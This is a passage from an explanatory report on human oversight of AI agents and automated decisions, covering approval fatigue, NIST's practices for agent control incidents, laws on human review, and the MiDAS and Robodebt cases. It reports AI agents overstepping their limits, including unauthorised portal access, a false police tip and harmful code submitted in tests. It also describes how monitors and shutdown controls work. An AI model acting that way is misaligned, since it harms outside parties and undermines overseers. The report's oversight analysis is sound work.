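The paper also raises a newer concern, that approvals from tired users could affect the agent's training. Developers may treat an approval as a sign that the agent did well. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training could favour confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim, which would make the next user even less likely to look closely. This could happen without anyone intending it. The paper describes this loop as possible but does not measure it.

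The planted-command study supports the first part of the argument, that people approve dangerous actions. It provides much less evidence on whether they get worse over time, because each developer faced one planted command in one session. The evidence for lasting damage includes users' own accounts and a study of brain activity during essay writing, neither of which measures how well people oversee agents. A better test would plant commands for the same developers in their first week and again six months later.

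Mitchell and colleagues disagree with those who expect users to adapt to agents as they did to search engines. A search engine returns a page for the user to judge, they argue, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, often in the middle of a long plan. They also think agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. Anthropic's data show that users do adapt, but partly by approving everything automatically, so it is hard to tell whether they are becoming more skilled at oversight or giving it up.

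Others hope for better explanations and logs. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these are necessary but doubt that a tired person will read them. A third objection is that well-aligned agents will not need oversight. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has demonstrated such agents, and that training on users' preferences would not produce them if users prefer outputs that discourage scrutiny.

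Their proposed remedies fall into six groups.

| Remedy | What it could mean in the benefits office |
|---|---|
| Strategic friction | The reviewer writes down which files she would merge before she sees the agent's list |
| Decision design | The agent finishes all the merges in a copy, then shows them together for approval |
| Behavioural monitoring | The office plants wrong merges and checks whether the reviewer rejects them |
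| Training and exercises | Staff regularly merge some files without the agent |
| Workload and scheduling | Reviewers take breaks and rotate between tasks |
| Role design | The person who approves merges has no target for clearing duplicates |

The evidence for these remedies is uneven. Judging first did not help doctors in the heart-sound trial. Planted errors at least measure the problem, and an office could respond to a missed one by giving the reviewer a break or more training. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest tracking whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise. But they warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to satisfy the measure. For example, a reviewer who knows that the office flags fast approvals can wait before clicking.

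Roles are hard to design for someone who uses an agent alone, because she both wants the result and has to check it. An office can more easily give these two jobs to different people, but this takes a second person's time.

### Fewer, better-chosen approvals

Suppose the benefits agent makes 200 requests a day, of which two are harmful. A reviewer who spends ten seconds on each needs 33 minutes, and 99% of the requests she reviews are harmless. The office could instead let the agent read files and edit a copy of the records without approval, and require approval only for actions that have effects outside the office or can't be undone. If that leaves ten requests, including the two harmful ones, she can spend more than three minutes on each in the same 33 minutes. One request in five is now harmful, so she is also less likely to assume that a request is safe.

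This works only if the harmful requests are among the ten, so the office should choose the ten by the harm each action could do, not by the agent's confidence. It should also expect some errors to enter through steps that look harmless. Each wrong merge was an ordinary edit, and the reviewer would see its effect only when the agent asked to send the letters. That request should show her the merges behind the letters, because "send 800 letters" alone would not help her.

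Fixed limits on the agent can reduce the harm from errors the reviewer misses. If the agent can send only 50 letters on the first day, about five will go to wrongly merged claimants, and some of them may phone the office before the agent sends the other 750. The limit delays everyone else's letters, so the office might raise it once the first batches prove correct.

Mondaq's *Multi Agency Guidance On Securing Agentic AI Systems* summarises guidance that security agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published in May 2026. The agencies recommend starting with clearly defined, low-risk tasks, and list giving an agent more access than its task needs among the main risks. They also call human oversight an essential prerequisite. Limiting access is probably more dependable than oversight, because an agent that cannot reach the backups cannot delete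 them, even if its user is too tired to notice a mistake.

### Two incidents in 2026

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of the breach in August and notified the Australian government on 10 September. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* reports 84 days between the breach and the notice, which puts the breach at about 18 June.

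| Stage | Time taken |
|---|---|
| From access to OpenAI's awareness | 44 to 74 days |
| From awareness to notice | 10 to 40 days |
| Total | 84 days |

The ranges reflect uncertainty about when in August OpenAI discovered the breach. Even on the shortest estimate, OpenAI took over six weeks to notice it. A reporting deadline could have shortened only the second stage, after the discovery. For comparison, The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* mentions a US Senate bill that would give large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon 72 hours to report security incidents.

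Other companies were slow too. TechRadar's article, by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, reports that a false tip from an Anthropic model to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days, and that Google took about four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model. By its count, four AI companies disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised actions during training or evaluation between July and October, and about half of them reached an outside party. Mitiga has a commercial interest in the subject, but its co-founder sensibly advises organisations to keep their own records of what agents do in their systems, store those records where no agent can alter them, and verify any account an agent gives of its own actions.

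The other incident ended sooner, when a human maintainer rejected harmful code from an agent during tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced AI. Maintainers decide which changes enter a software project, so the code needed this maintainer's approval. Unlike the developers in the planted-command study, maintainers routinely judge other people's code and often reject it. This difference may matter, because a user who approves her own agent's request usually wants the work to continue. One rejection is too little evidence to estimate how often maintainers would accept such code, though, and most systems that an agent can reach have nobody in that position.

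### Ten practices for agents that exceed their instructions

On 16 October 2026, NIST published ten voluntary practices for such incidents with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). They are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents with little supervision, though they may also apply to organisations that use them. They use the term "super intelligence", or SI, for AI, as other recent federal documents do.

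According to the National Law Review, an *SI control incident* occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures that define the scope of the task or ensure human oversight. A *near-miss* is an event that did not become an incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The system is the source of a control incident, rather than the target as in an ordinary cybersecurity incident.

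An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it. If an attacker hides instructions in a web page and the agent follows them, the result is not a control incident. The 40 wrong merges would not count either, because the agent was doing its assigned task, but doing it badly. An organisation that records only control incidents could therefore miss most of the errors its agents make.

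The table divides each practice into parts that can work without waiting for anyone and parts that depend on people. The division is approximate because an organisation could automate more or less of each practice.

| Practice | Can work automatically | Depends on people |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical controls | Limits on access; rapid blocking | Designing and testing the controls |
| 2. Readiness | | Risk assessments, drills, leaders' approval to start |
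| 3. Monitoring | Real-time monitors; decoys that reveal an agent outside its limits | Defining each agent's limits |
| 4. Securing the monitors | Keeping agents away from monitoring logs | Testing the monitors with simulated attacks |
| 5. Evidence | Time-stamped logs | Verifying the key facts |
| 6. Shutdown | Stopping affected agents and pausing similar ones | Repairing compromised systems |
| 7. Recovery | Replaying the incident against the new controls | Deciding whether to restart |
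| 8. Affected parties | | Notifying them and sharing timelines |
| 9. Government | | Reporting what the law requires, and more if willing |
| 10. The public | | Deciding what to publish |

If an agent acts every two seconds and the engineer on call needs ten minutes to respond, the agent will have taken 300 actions before she starts. Only the automatic parts of practices 1, 3 and 6 can limit what happens in those ten minutes. She still has to find out what the agent did and decide when it can run again.

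Operators can use a sensitive trigger for automatic shutdown because an agent in training or testing, unlike a car in traffic, usually has an obvious safe state. False alarms will sometimes stop harmless work and waste time and computing power, but failing to stop a dangerous agent can harm people who never agreed to take part in the test. The Vanguard USA reports that the agencies also want policies for shutting agents down when a monitor fails or someone tampers with it. This partly answers Bainbridge's question about who notices when the alarm system is not working, because losing the monitor would stop the agent.

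Before restarting an agent after an incident, operators should check that the monitors, logs and shutdown mechanisms work, and that the stronger controls would have caught the original incident. If the incident happened during training, they should also avoid a recovery method that reinforces the behaviour or teaches the agent to hide it. Senior leaders should allow a run to start or resume only if they are satisfied with the risk. This lets them decide when there is time to think, although they may be under pressure to release a product.

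Outside organisations get less help. Practice 8 calls on operators to notify anyone whose systems an agent compromised, but operators can do this only after they notice the compromise. TechRadar's contributor also objects that the monitoring covers the agent's model, software, computer and network, but not the accounts and access tokens through which it acts in other systems. These accounts and tokens are often the only traces of the agent an affected organisation can see.

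Lawyers at a US firm, writing in the National Law Review, expect the practices to become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably, and the definitions to appear in contracts and insurance forms. If that happens, both could matter in court even though they are voluntary.

### What NIST plans next

NIST's Internal Report 8621 summarises the May workshop, which had more than 400 participants, and sets out plans for broader guidance. MeriTalk reports that NIST will update SP 800-61, its main guide to responding to cybersecurity incidents. Part A would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems, and a possible Part B would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm. Part B could matter more for undetected errors, because it could cover the wrong merges and the missed bleed, which involve neither an attacker nor an agent that exceeds its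 instructions.

NIST also plans to examine what organisations should log and how they should share evidence. ExecutiveGov reports that investigators may not be able to reproduce an agent's failure, because the same system can behave differently under similar conditions. They depend instead on records made at the time, which may belong to several companies. The benefits office might have the database log, while its software supplier has the agent's instructions and the developer has the record of the model's reasoning. Workshop participants recommended contracts with audit rights, duties to preserve evidence and clauses on notifying customers of incidents.

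Keeping more records creates a privacy problem, because a complete log of the benefits agent's work would contain the personal details of thousands of claimants. Participants recognised this conflict but did not resolve it. The plans also have no deadlines.

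## Human review for people affected by a decision

In the benefits office, the agent sent 80 letters to claimants whose files it had wrongly merged with someone else's. A recipient can often spot the mistake faster than any reviewer because she knows she never had the other person's job.

A human reviewer can protect the person affected by deciding her case before a cut takes effect, or by reconsidering the decision afterwards if she asks. Deciding beforehand also protects people who would never complain. Reconsideration can bring in evidence that the office doesn't have.

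### What it takes to find the error

Suppose a claimant gets a letter cutting her payments because her file was merged with another woman's and includes that woman's wages. An official who has to approve the cut sees what looks like an ordinary record of one person with two jobs. To find the error, the official would have to open the original files or ask the claimant.

If the claimant has to appeal instead, the notice must reach her and give a reason. If it said "your income has changed", she would look through her own payslips, but if it said "you earned €900 at a bakery in March", she would see the mistake at once. She also needs access to the data so she can point to the other woman's tax number. The reviewer must have the power to reverse the cut and be willing to believe the computer is wrong. If notice, reasons, data and reviewer each work for 80% of the people wrongly affected, independently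 of the others, only about 41% get a correction, even if everyone who can appeal does.

### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 22 therefore generally requires a human to make the decision, but some of the exceptions allow human review afterwards instead.

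The word "solely" seems to let a company avoid the rule by having an employee confirm each output and saying that a person decided. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a score from SCHUFA, which argued that it only calculated scores and that the lender made the decision. The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. Otherwise, the applicant could not get an explanation from either company, because the lender would not know how SCHUFA had reached the score and SCHUFA would have no duty to tell her.

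It is still unclear how strongly a lender has to rely on a score. Suppose a bank refuses 97 of every 100 applicants with low scores. Its staff may be copying the score, or they may read every file carefully and find that the score is usually right. The most informative cases are applicants whose other documents contradict the score. If the bank refuses them too, its staff are probably adding very little.

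In February 2025, the court held that an Austrian customer who had failed an automated credit check for a €10-a-month mobile phone contract could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the data. It added that a complex formula would not be enough. An acceptable explanation might describe how different data would have changed the result, which AESIA also recommends.

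The UK inherited Article 22 and has since loosened it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 generally allows significant automated decisions, whereas most previously required a person to be involved beforehand. It sets tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. The organisation must inform the person affected and let them make representations, obtain human intervention after the decision, and contest it. These duties apply if there was "no meaningful human involvement", and anyone assessing this must consider how far the decision relied on profiling.

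California's rules, which apply from 1 January 2027, define human involvement more precisely. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026), they cover a system only if it substantially replaces human decision-making. To count as involved, a reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it alongside other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. If nobody meets this test, the business must offer either an opt-out or a human appeal, with some exceptions. Taft's *Reminder* (2026), a law firm note, points out that an opt-out in practice requires a second process that works without the system.

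The British and Californian rules give businesses an incentive to add a human reviewer, whether or not the reviewer catches errors. If a recruiter in California analyses each file but accepts all of the system's wrong rejections, the applicants have no right under these rules to opt out or appeal.

### Colorado's standard for reviewers

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, gives an organisation duties whenever a system's output is more than a minor factor in an important decision and affects the outcome. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) stresses that an organisation is not exempt just because a person reviews every output. Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026) gives the example of a manager who mainly interviews the applicants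 an AI tool ranks highest.

Suppose the supermarket chain with the recruitment filter operates in Colorado. It must post a notice that it uses the filter. Within 30 days of rejecting an applicant, it must describe the decision and the filter's role in plain language and explain her rights. She can then ask how to correct wrong data and request "meaningful human review", which the chain must offer "to the extent commercially reasonable".

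The reviewer must have training and the authority to override the decision. She must consider the relevant primary evidence available and not default to the system's output. She also needs enough information to understand the output's limits and the main factors behind it. These requirements are much more specific than Article 22, which does not describe the person who intervenes.

The right to correct data covers facts but not opinions, predictions or scores. An applicant can use it if the filter wrongly recorded that she has no certificate, but if the filter recorded her foreign certificate accurately and gave it too little weight, she has to rely on the review.

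While drafting its rules, Colorado changed how much an applicant should be told. The August draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), required the principal reasons for the outcome and did not accept vague references to internal policies. In one example, an organisation refuses to help a home buyer with closing costs because her income is above the $75,000 limit. A buyer who was told this but earned $57,000 would immediately see that something was wrong.

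Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026) reports that the October draft dropped the separate requirement to give principal reasons, though several examples still mentioned them. National Law Review's *Colorado’s AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026) still lists principal reasons among the required contents of a notice, so lawyers who read the same draft described it differently. In Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment to the state, Kerry Thornhill argues that people must be able to identify the grounds of a decision and investigate what may be wrong. A notice saying "You scored 4 out of 100" gives the chain's 600 wrongly rejected applicants nothing to dispute. If it said "No recognised certificate" instead, some of them would object, and a handful of objections could be enough to reveal the common cause.

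According to Mondaq, the October draft gave organisations ten days to acknowledge a request for review and 45 days to complete it. It protected reviewers from steering and retaliation, and did not allow automated decision-making technology to perform the review. It presumed that review was commercially reasonable if the outcome severely and irreversibly denied someone a basic need such as food or shelter. An organisation could rebut this by showing that review was impossible or could not change the outcome. In other cases, whether review was commercially reasonable depended on factors such as the harm, the cost and the organisation's size.

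These deadlines could be too slow for a job applicant. If the chain sends its notice on day 30 and she asks for a review that day, the answer may come on day 75, by which time somebody else will probably have the job. National Law Review reports that the draft would pause an adverse outcome, where possible, while the organisation corrects the data. This pause would help a tenant facing eviction more than a job applicant.

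Business groups objected to the workload. CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, warned that companies would spread their resources over many low-stakes notices and have less time for people with serious outcomes. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, said the state had published no quantitative estimate of the costs and asked for at least 12 months to comply. CCIA's concern is reasonable because reviewers have limited hours, but it supports ranking requests by harm at least as well as it supports sending fewer notices, which would leave some applicants unable to request a review.

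The state adopted final rules in November. PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* reports that the rules specify when a company can decline a request for review. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) explains that the AI company xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the rules to ask a federal court to block the act. A court order bars the attorney general from enforcing the act until 14 days after the court rules on that motion.

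The act may do little for people who claim public benefits. It lists public benefits as a covered area, but Mondaq reports that the department does not think the act applies to state and local governments. The act also excludes activities related to fraud-prevention technology. A state system that accuses claimants of fraud would probably fall outside the act for both reasons.

### Arizona's rule for insurers

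Since July 2026, the Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025) has required a health insurer's medical director to individually review each denial based on medical necessity before the insurer issues it. This covers claims for payment and requests for *prior authorisation* (the insurer's approval before treatment). The director must use independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source.

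An earlier version of the Arizona Legislature's act would have banned using AI to deny claims on medical grounds. The final act doesn't mention AI, so it applies equally to a recommendation from a nurse, a contractor or a simple checklist. That seems sensible, because a patient is no better off if a person made the unchecked mistake.

A doctor's involvement can mean very little, though. ProPublica, a news organisation, reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied over 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report. Arizona's act should rule out approving denials in bulk, but it sets no minimum review time and does not specify what evidence the director must read. Arizona has also stopped requiring the director to sign denials of prior authorisation, according to ResourcePro's *Arizona Clarifies 2025 Health Insurance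 Denial Rules*, although insurers must keep a record of who was responsible.

| Law | Decisions it covers | When a person takes part | Standard for that person |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated, including a score on which a lender draws strongly | Beforehand, or on request under some exceptions | Not defined in the article |
| UK act of 2025 | No meaningful human involvement | On request | Involvement must be meaningful |
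| California | No reviewer who can interpret, analyse and change the decision | On request, if the business offers an appeal instead of an opt-out | Authority to overturn the decision |
| Colorado | Output is more than a minor factor and affects the outcome | On request, if commercially reasonable | Trained, considers primary evidence, does not default to the output |
| Arizona | Health-insurance denials based on medical necessity | Beforehand | A medical director using independent judgement |

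### Michigan's fraud system

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS). Until August 2015, MiDAS could accuse a claimant of fraud, rule against them and start collecting money without an employee looking at the case.

Claimants in a federal lawsuit, *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, said MiDAS made the faulty inference by spreading the wages an employer reported for a quarter evenly over its weeks. Suppose a woman earned $5,200 in the first eight weeks of a quarter, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other five. Her wages average $400 a week over the 13 weeks, so MiDAS would assume she had earned $400 in each week of unemployment, and her truthful report of zero would look like a lie.

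MiDAS then sent her a questionnaire and gave her ten days to answer. It often sent this to an online account she had no reason to check, because she had stopped claiming benefits months or years earlier. Fraud requires intent, and if she did not reply, the system inferred that she had deliberately deceived the agency. Many of the people who did not reply had never seen the questionnaire.

The penalty could be four times the disputed benefits, on top of repayment and interest. For $1,500 in benefits, a claimant could owe $7,500 before interest, and the state could take this money from her wages and tax refunds. Many people first learned of the accusation when the state took their money, after the deadline to appeal had passed.

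The agency later reviewed its fraud findings from this period.

| Who made the finding | Findings reviewed | Share wrong | Approximate number wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiDAS alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| MiDAS with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

Findings with human involvement were wrong about half as often, but nobody assigned cases to the two groups at random, so human involvement may not explain the whole difference. Even with human involvement, the error rate was 44%, which is far too high for accusations of fraud. Staff who start from a file that already treats wages as undisclosed may well confirm the accusation.

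Individual appeals, lawyers who noticed that their clients' cases looked alike, and a 2015 federal lawsuit revealed the scale of the problem. The state stopped the fully automatic findings and refunded about $21 million. In 2022, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* that claimants could sue the state for damages for taking their property without due process. The state then agreed to a $20 million settlement, nine years after MiDAS started.

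### Australia's Robodebt

Australia made a very similar inference on a larger scale. From 2015 to 2019, the Robodebt scheme compared the income people had reported while on benefits with their annual income in tax records. It used a simple rule, with no machine learning. If a person did not explain a difference, the system divided their annual income by 26 and treated the result as their income in every fortnight.

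Suppose a man earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost his job and claimed benefits for the other half. His annual income was A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. The system would count A$1,000 of income in each of the 13 fortnights when he earned nothing, and would bill him for much of his benefit. This method is accurate only for people with steady incomes, which people who move on and off benefits rarely have.

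Before Robodebt, officials who saw a mismatch could ask the employer for payroll records. The scheme largely removed that step and left recipients to find payslips or bank statements, sometimes from years earlier and for jobs with employers that no longer existed. This saved the government staff time by moving the work to people who were far less able to do it.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in 2023, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The law required officials to establish what a person had earned in each fortnight, which average income could not show. Some people did owe money, but a debt based only on averaging had no legal basis whatever the true amount, so the rate of errors in individual cases would understate the problem. The government claimed over A$1.7 billion in such debts from about 433,000 people.

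In 2017, members of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals identified the error and began to rule that averaging could not prove a debt. The department accepted the results for the people who had appealed but kept using averaging for everyone else. It did not appeal the rulings to a higher level, where a published decision could have settled the question. Government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging did not fit the law.

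The scheme ended only after a legal challenge in the Federal Court. In November 2019, the government conceded that a debt it had claimed from Deanna Amato was unlawful. It later refunded the money it had collected and settled a class action for A$112 million. In September 2025, it agreed to pay a further A$475 million. These payments could not repair all the harm. The commission had heard from the mothers of two young men who took their own lives after receiving debt notices.

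### Denials that nobody appeals

Robodebt's managers ignored the evidence from successful appeals. People can also read too much into appeals, and some of the best figures showing why come from US health insurance.

KFF, a health policy research organisation, found that insurers fully or partly denied 3.2 million requests for prior authorisation in 2023 under Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to the US public insurance scheme for older people. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of these denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of those appealed. The figures do not separate decisions that involved AI from others.

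The reversal of about 82% of appealed denials does not show that about 82% of all denials were wrong. A 2023 lawsuit against the insurer UnitedHealth relies on a similar inference. It alleges that an algorithm for predicting how long patients need care has an error rate of over 90%, because over 90% of appealed denials are reversed. The lawsuit also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions.

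People who appeal are not a random sample. Doctors are more likely to help with appeals they expect to win. Patients may also win by sending a missing test result, and the denial may have been reasonable without it. But some patients with the strongest cases do not appeal because they are too ill to fill in forms, do not know that they can appeal, or pay for the treatment themselves.

For every 1,000 denials in the KFF data, about 117 led to an appeal, and 96 of those appeals succeeded. If every appeal was decided correctly, the following situations would produce these figures.

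| Wrong denials per 1,000 | Wrongly denied patients who appeal | Rightly denied patients who appeal |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 48% | 3% |
| 500 | 19% | 4% |
| 800 | 12% | 11% |

The true number of wrong denials could be anywhere from 96 to 979 per 1,000. Only the last row, where both groups appeal at nearly the same rate, comes close to the 82% a reader might assume. To narrow the range, an insurer or regulator could draw a random sample of denials that nobody appealed and have independent doctors make a new decision on each. A sample of 400 would give an estimate accurate to within about five percentage points, not counting the doctors' own mistakes.

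Appeals provide even less evidence in other insurance markets. KFF found that insurers on HealthCare.gov, the federal marketplace for individual health plans, denied 73 million in-network claims in 2023. Patients appealed fewer than 1% of those denials, and insurers reversed 44% of the ones appealed. A low number of appeals is therefore poor evidence that a system is working. According to the Arizona House of Representatives' summary of existing law, the state gives patients several levels of appeal, including an independent external review, but someone still has to start the process.

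### Deciding first or correcting later

There is a serious case for automated decisions with good appeals. A claimant with a straightforward application can be paid today instead of in three weeks, which may matter more to her than a small risk of error. A program also treats the same facts the same way, whereas two officials may not. If an office finds a mistake in the program's rule, it can search for every case the rule affected, which is harder to do with thousands of separate human judgements. Reviewing every case beforehand would also cost money, and reviewers can change correct decisions to wrong ones.

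These benefits depend on people using the appeals. Prior review corrects a larger share of the errors if

reviewers' catch rate > share of wrongly affected people who appeal × share of those who win

If reviewers catch half of the errors and 90% of valid appeals succeed, more than 56% of the people wrongly affected would have to appeal for appeals to correct more errors than reviewers do. Few systems are likely to come near that rate. An office can raise it by giving specific reasons for decisions, accepting appeals by phone and helping people find records. It can also reopen similar cases after each successful appeal, which helps people who never complained. Robodebt would have ended years earlier if the department had done that.

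Speed is a much better argument for automatic approvals than for automatic refusals. Suppose an office receives 10,000 applications and its system would approve 8,000. The office can pay those 8,000 people at once and have officials decide the other 2,000. At 20 minutes each, those decisions would take about 670 hours, compared with over 3,300 hours for all the applications. The system may still approve some people wrongly, but officials can audit the approvals later without leaving anyone short of food in the meantime.

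US constitutional law similarly distinguishes cases by harm. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court required officials to offer welfare recipients a hearing before stopping their payments, because someone with no other income may be unable to survive until an appeal. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), it allowed the government to stop disability benefits first and hold the hearing later. The court weighed three things: what the person stands to lose, how much an extra safeguard would reduce the risk of error, and what the safeguard would cost the government. Colorado's factors for commercially reasonable review closely resemble this test.

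There is good reason for a person to make the decision before it takes effect when the harm could be severe or hard to undo, as with an accusation of fraud, an eviction or the refusal of urgent treatment. For something small and reversible, such as a disputed €20 charge, an automatic decision with a quick appeal is probably better for most people.

For existing payments, a middle course is to let the system propose a cut, send the claimant the reasons, and keep paying her until she has had time to reply and a person has considered her answer. Michigan treated silence as agreement. To avoid that, an official should also check the cases where nobody replies. If the office proposes 500 cuts a month averaging €200 and waits one month before making each, the delay costs up to €100,000 a month, some of which it can recover from people who were not entitled to the money. The delay also means that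 the claimant with a stranger's wages in her file can still pay her rent while someone separates the two records.
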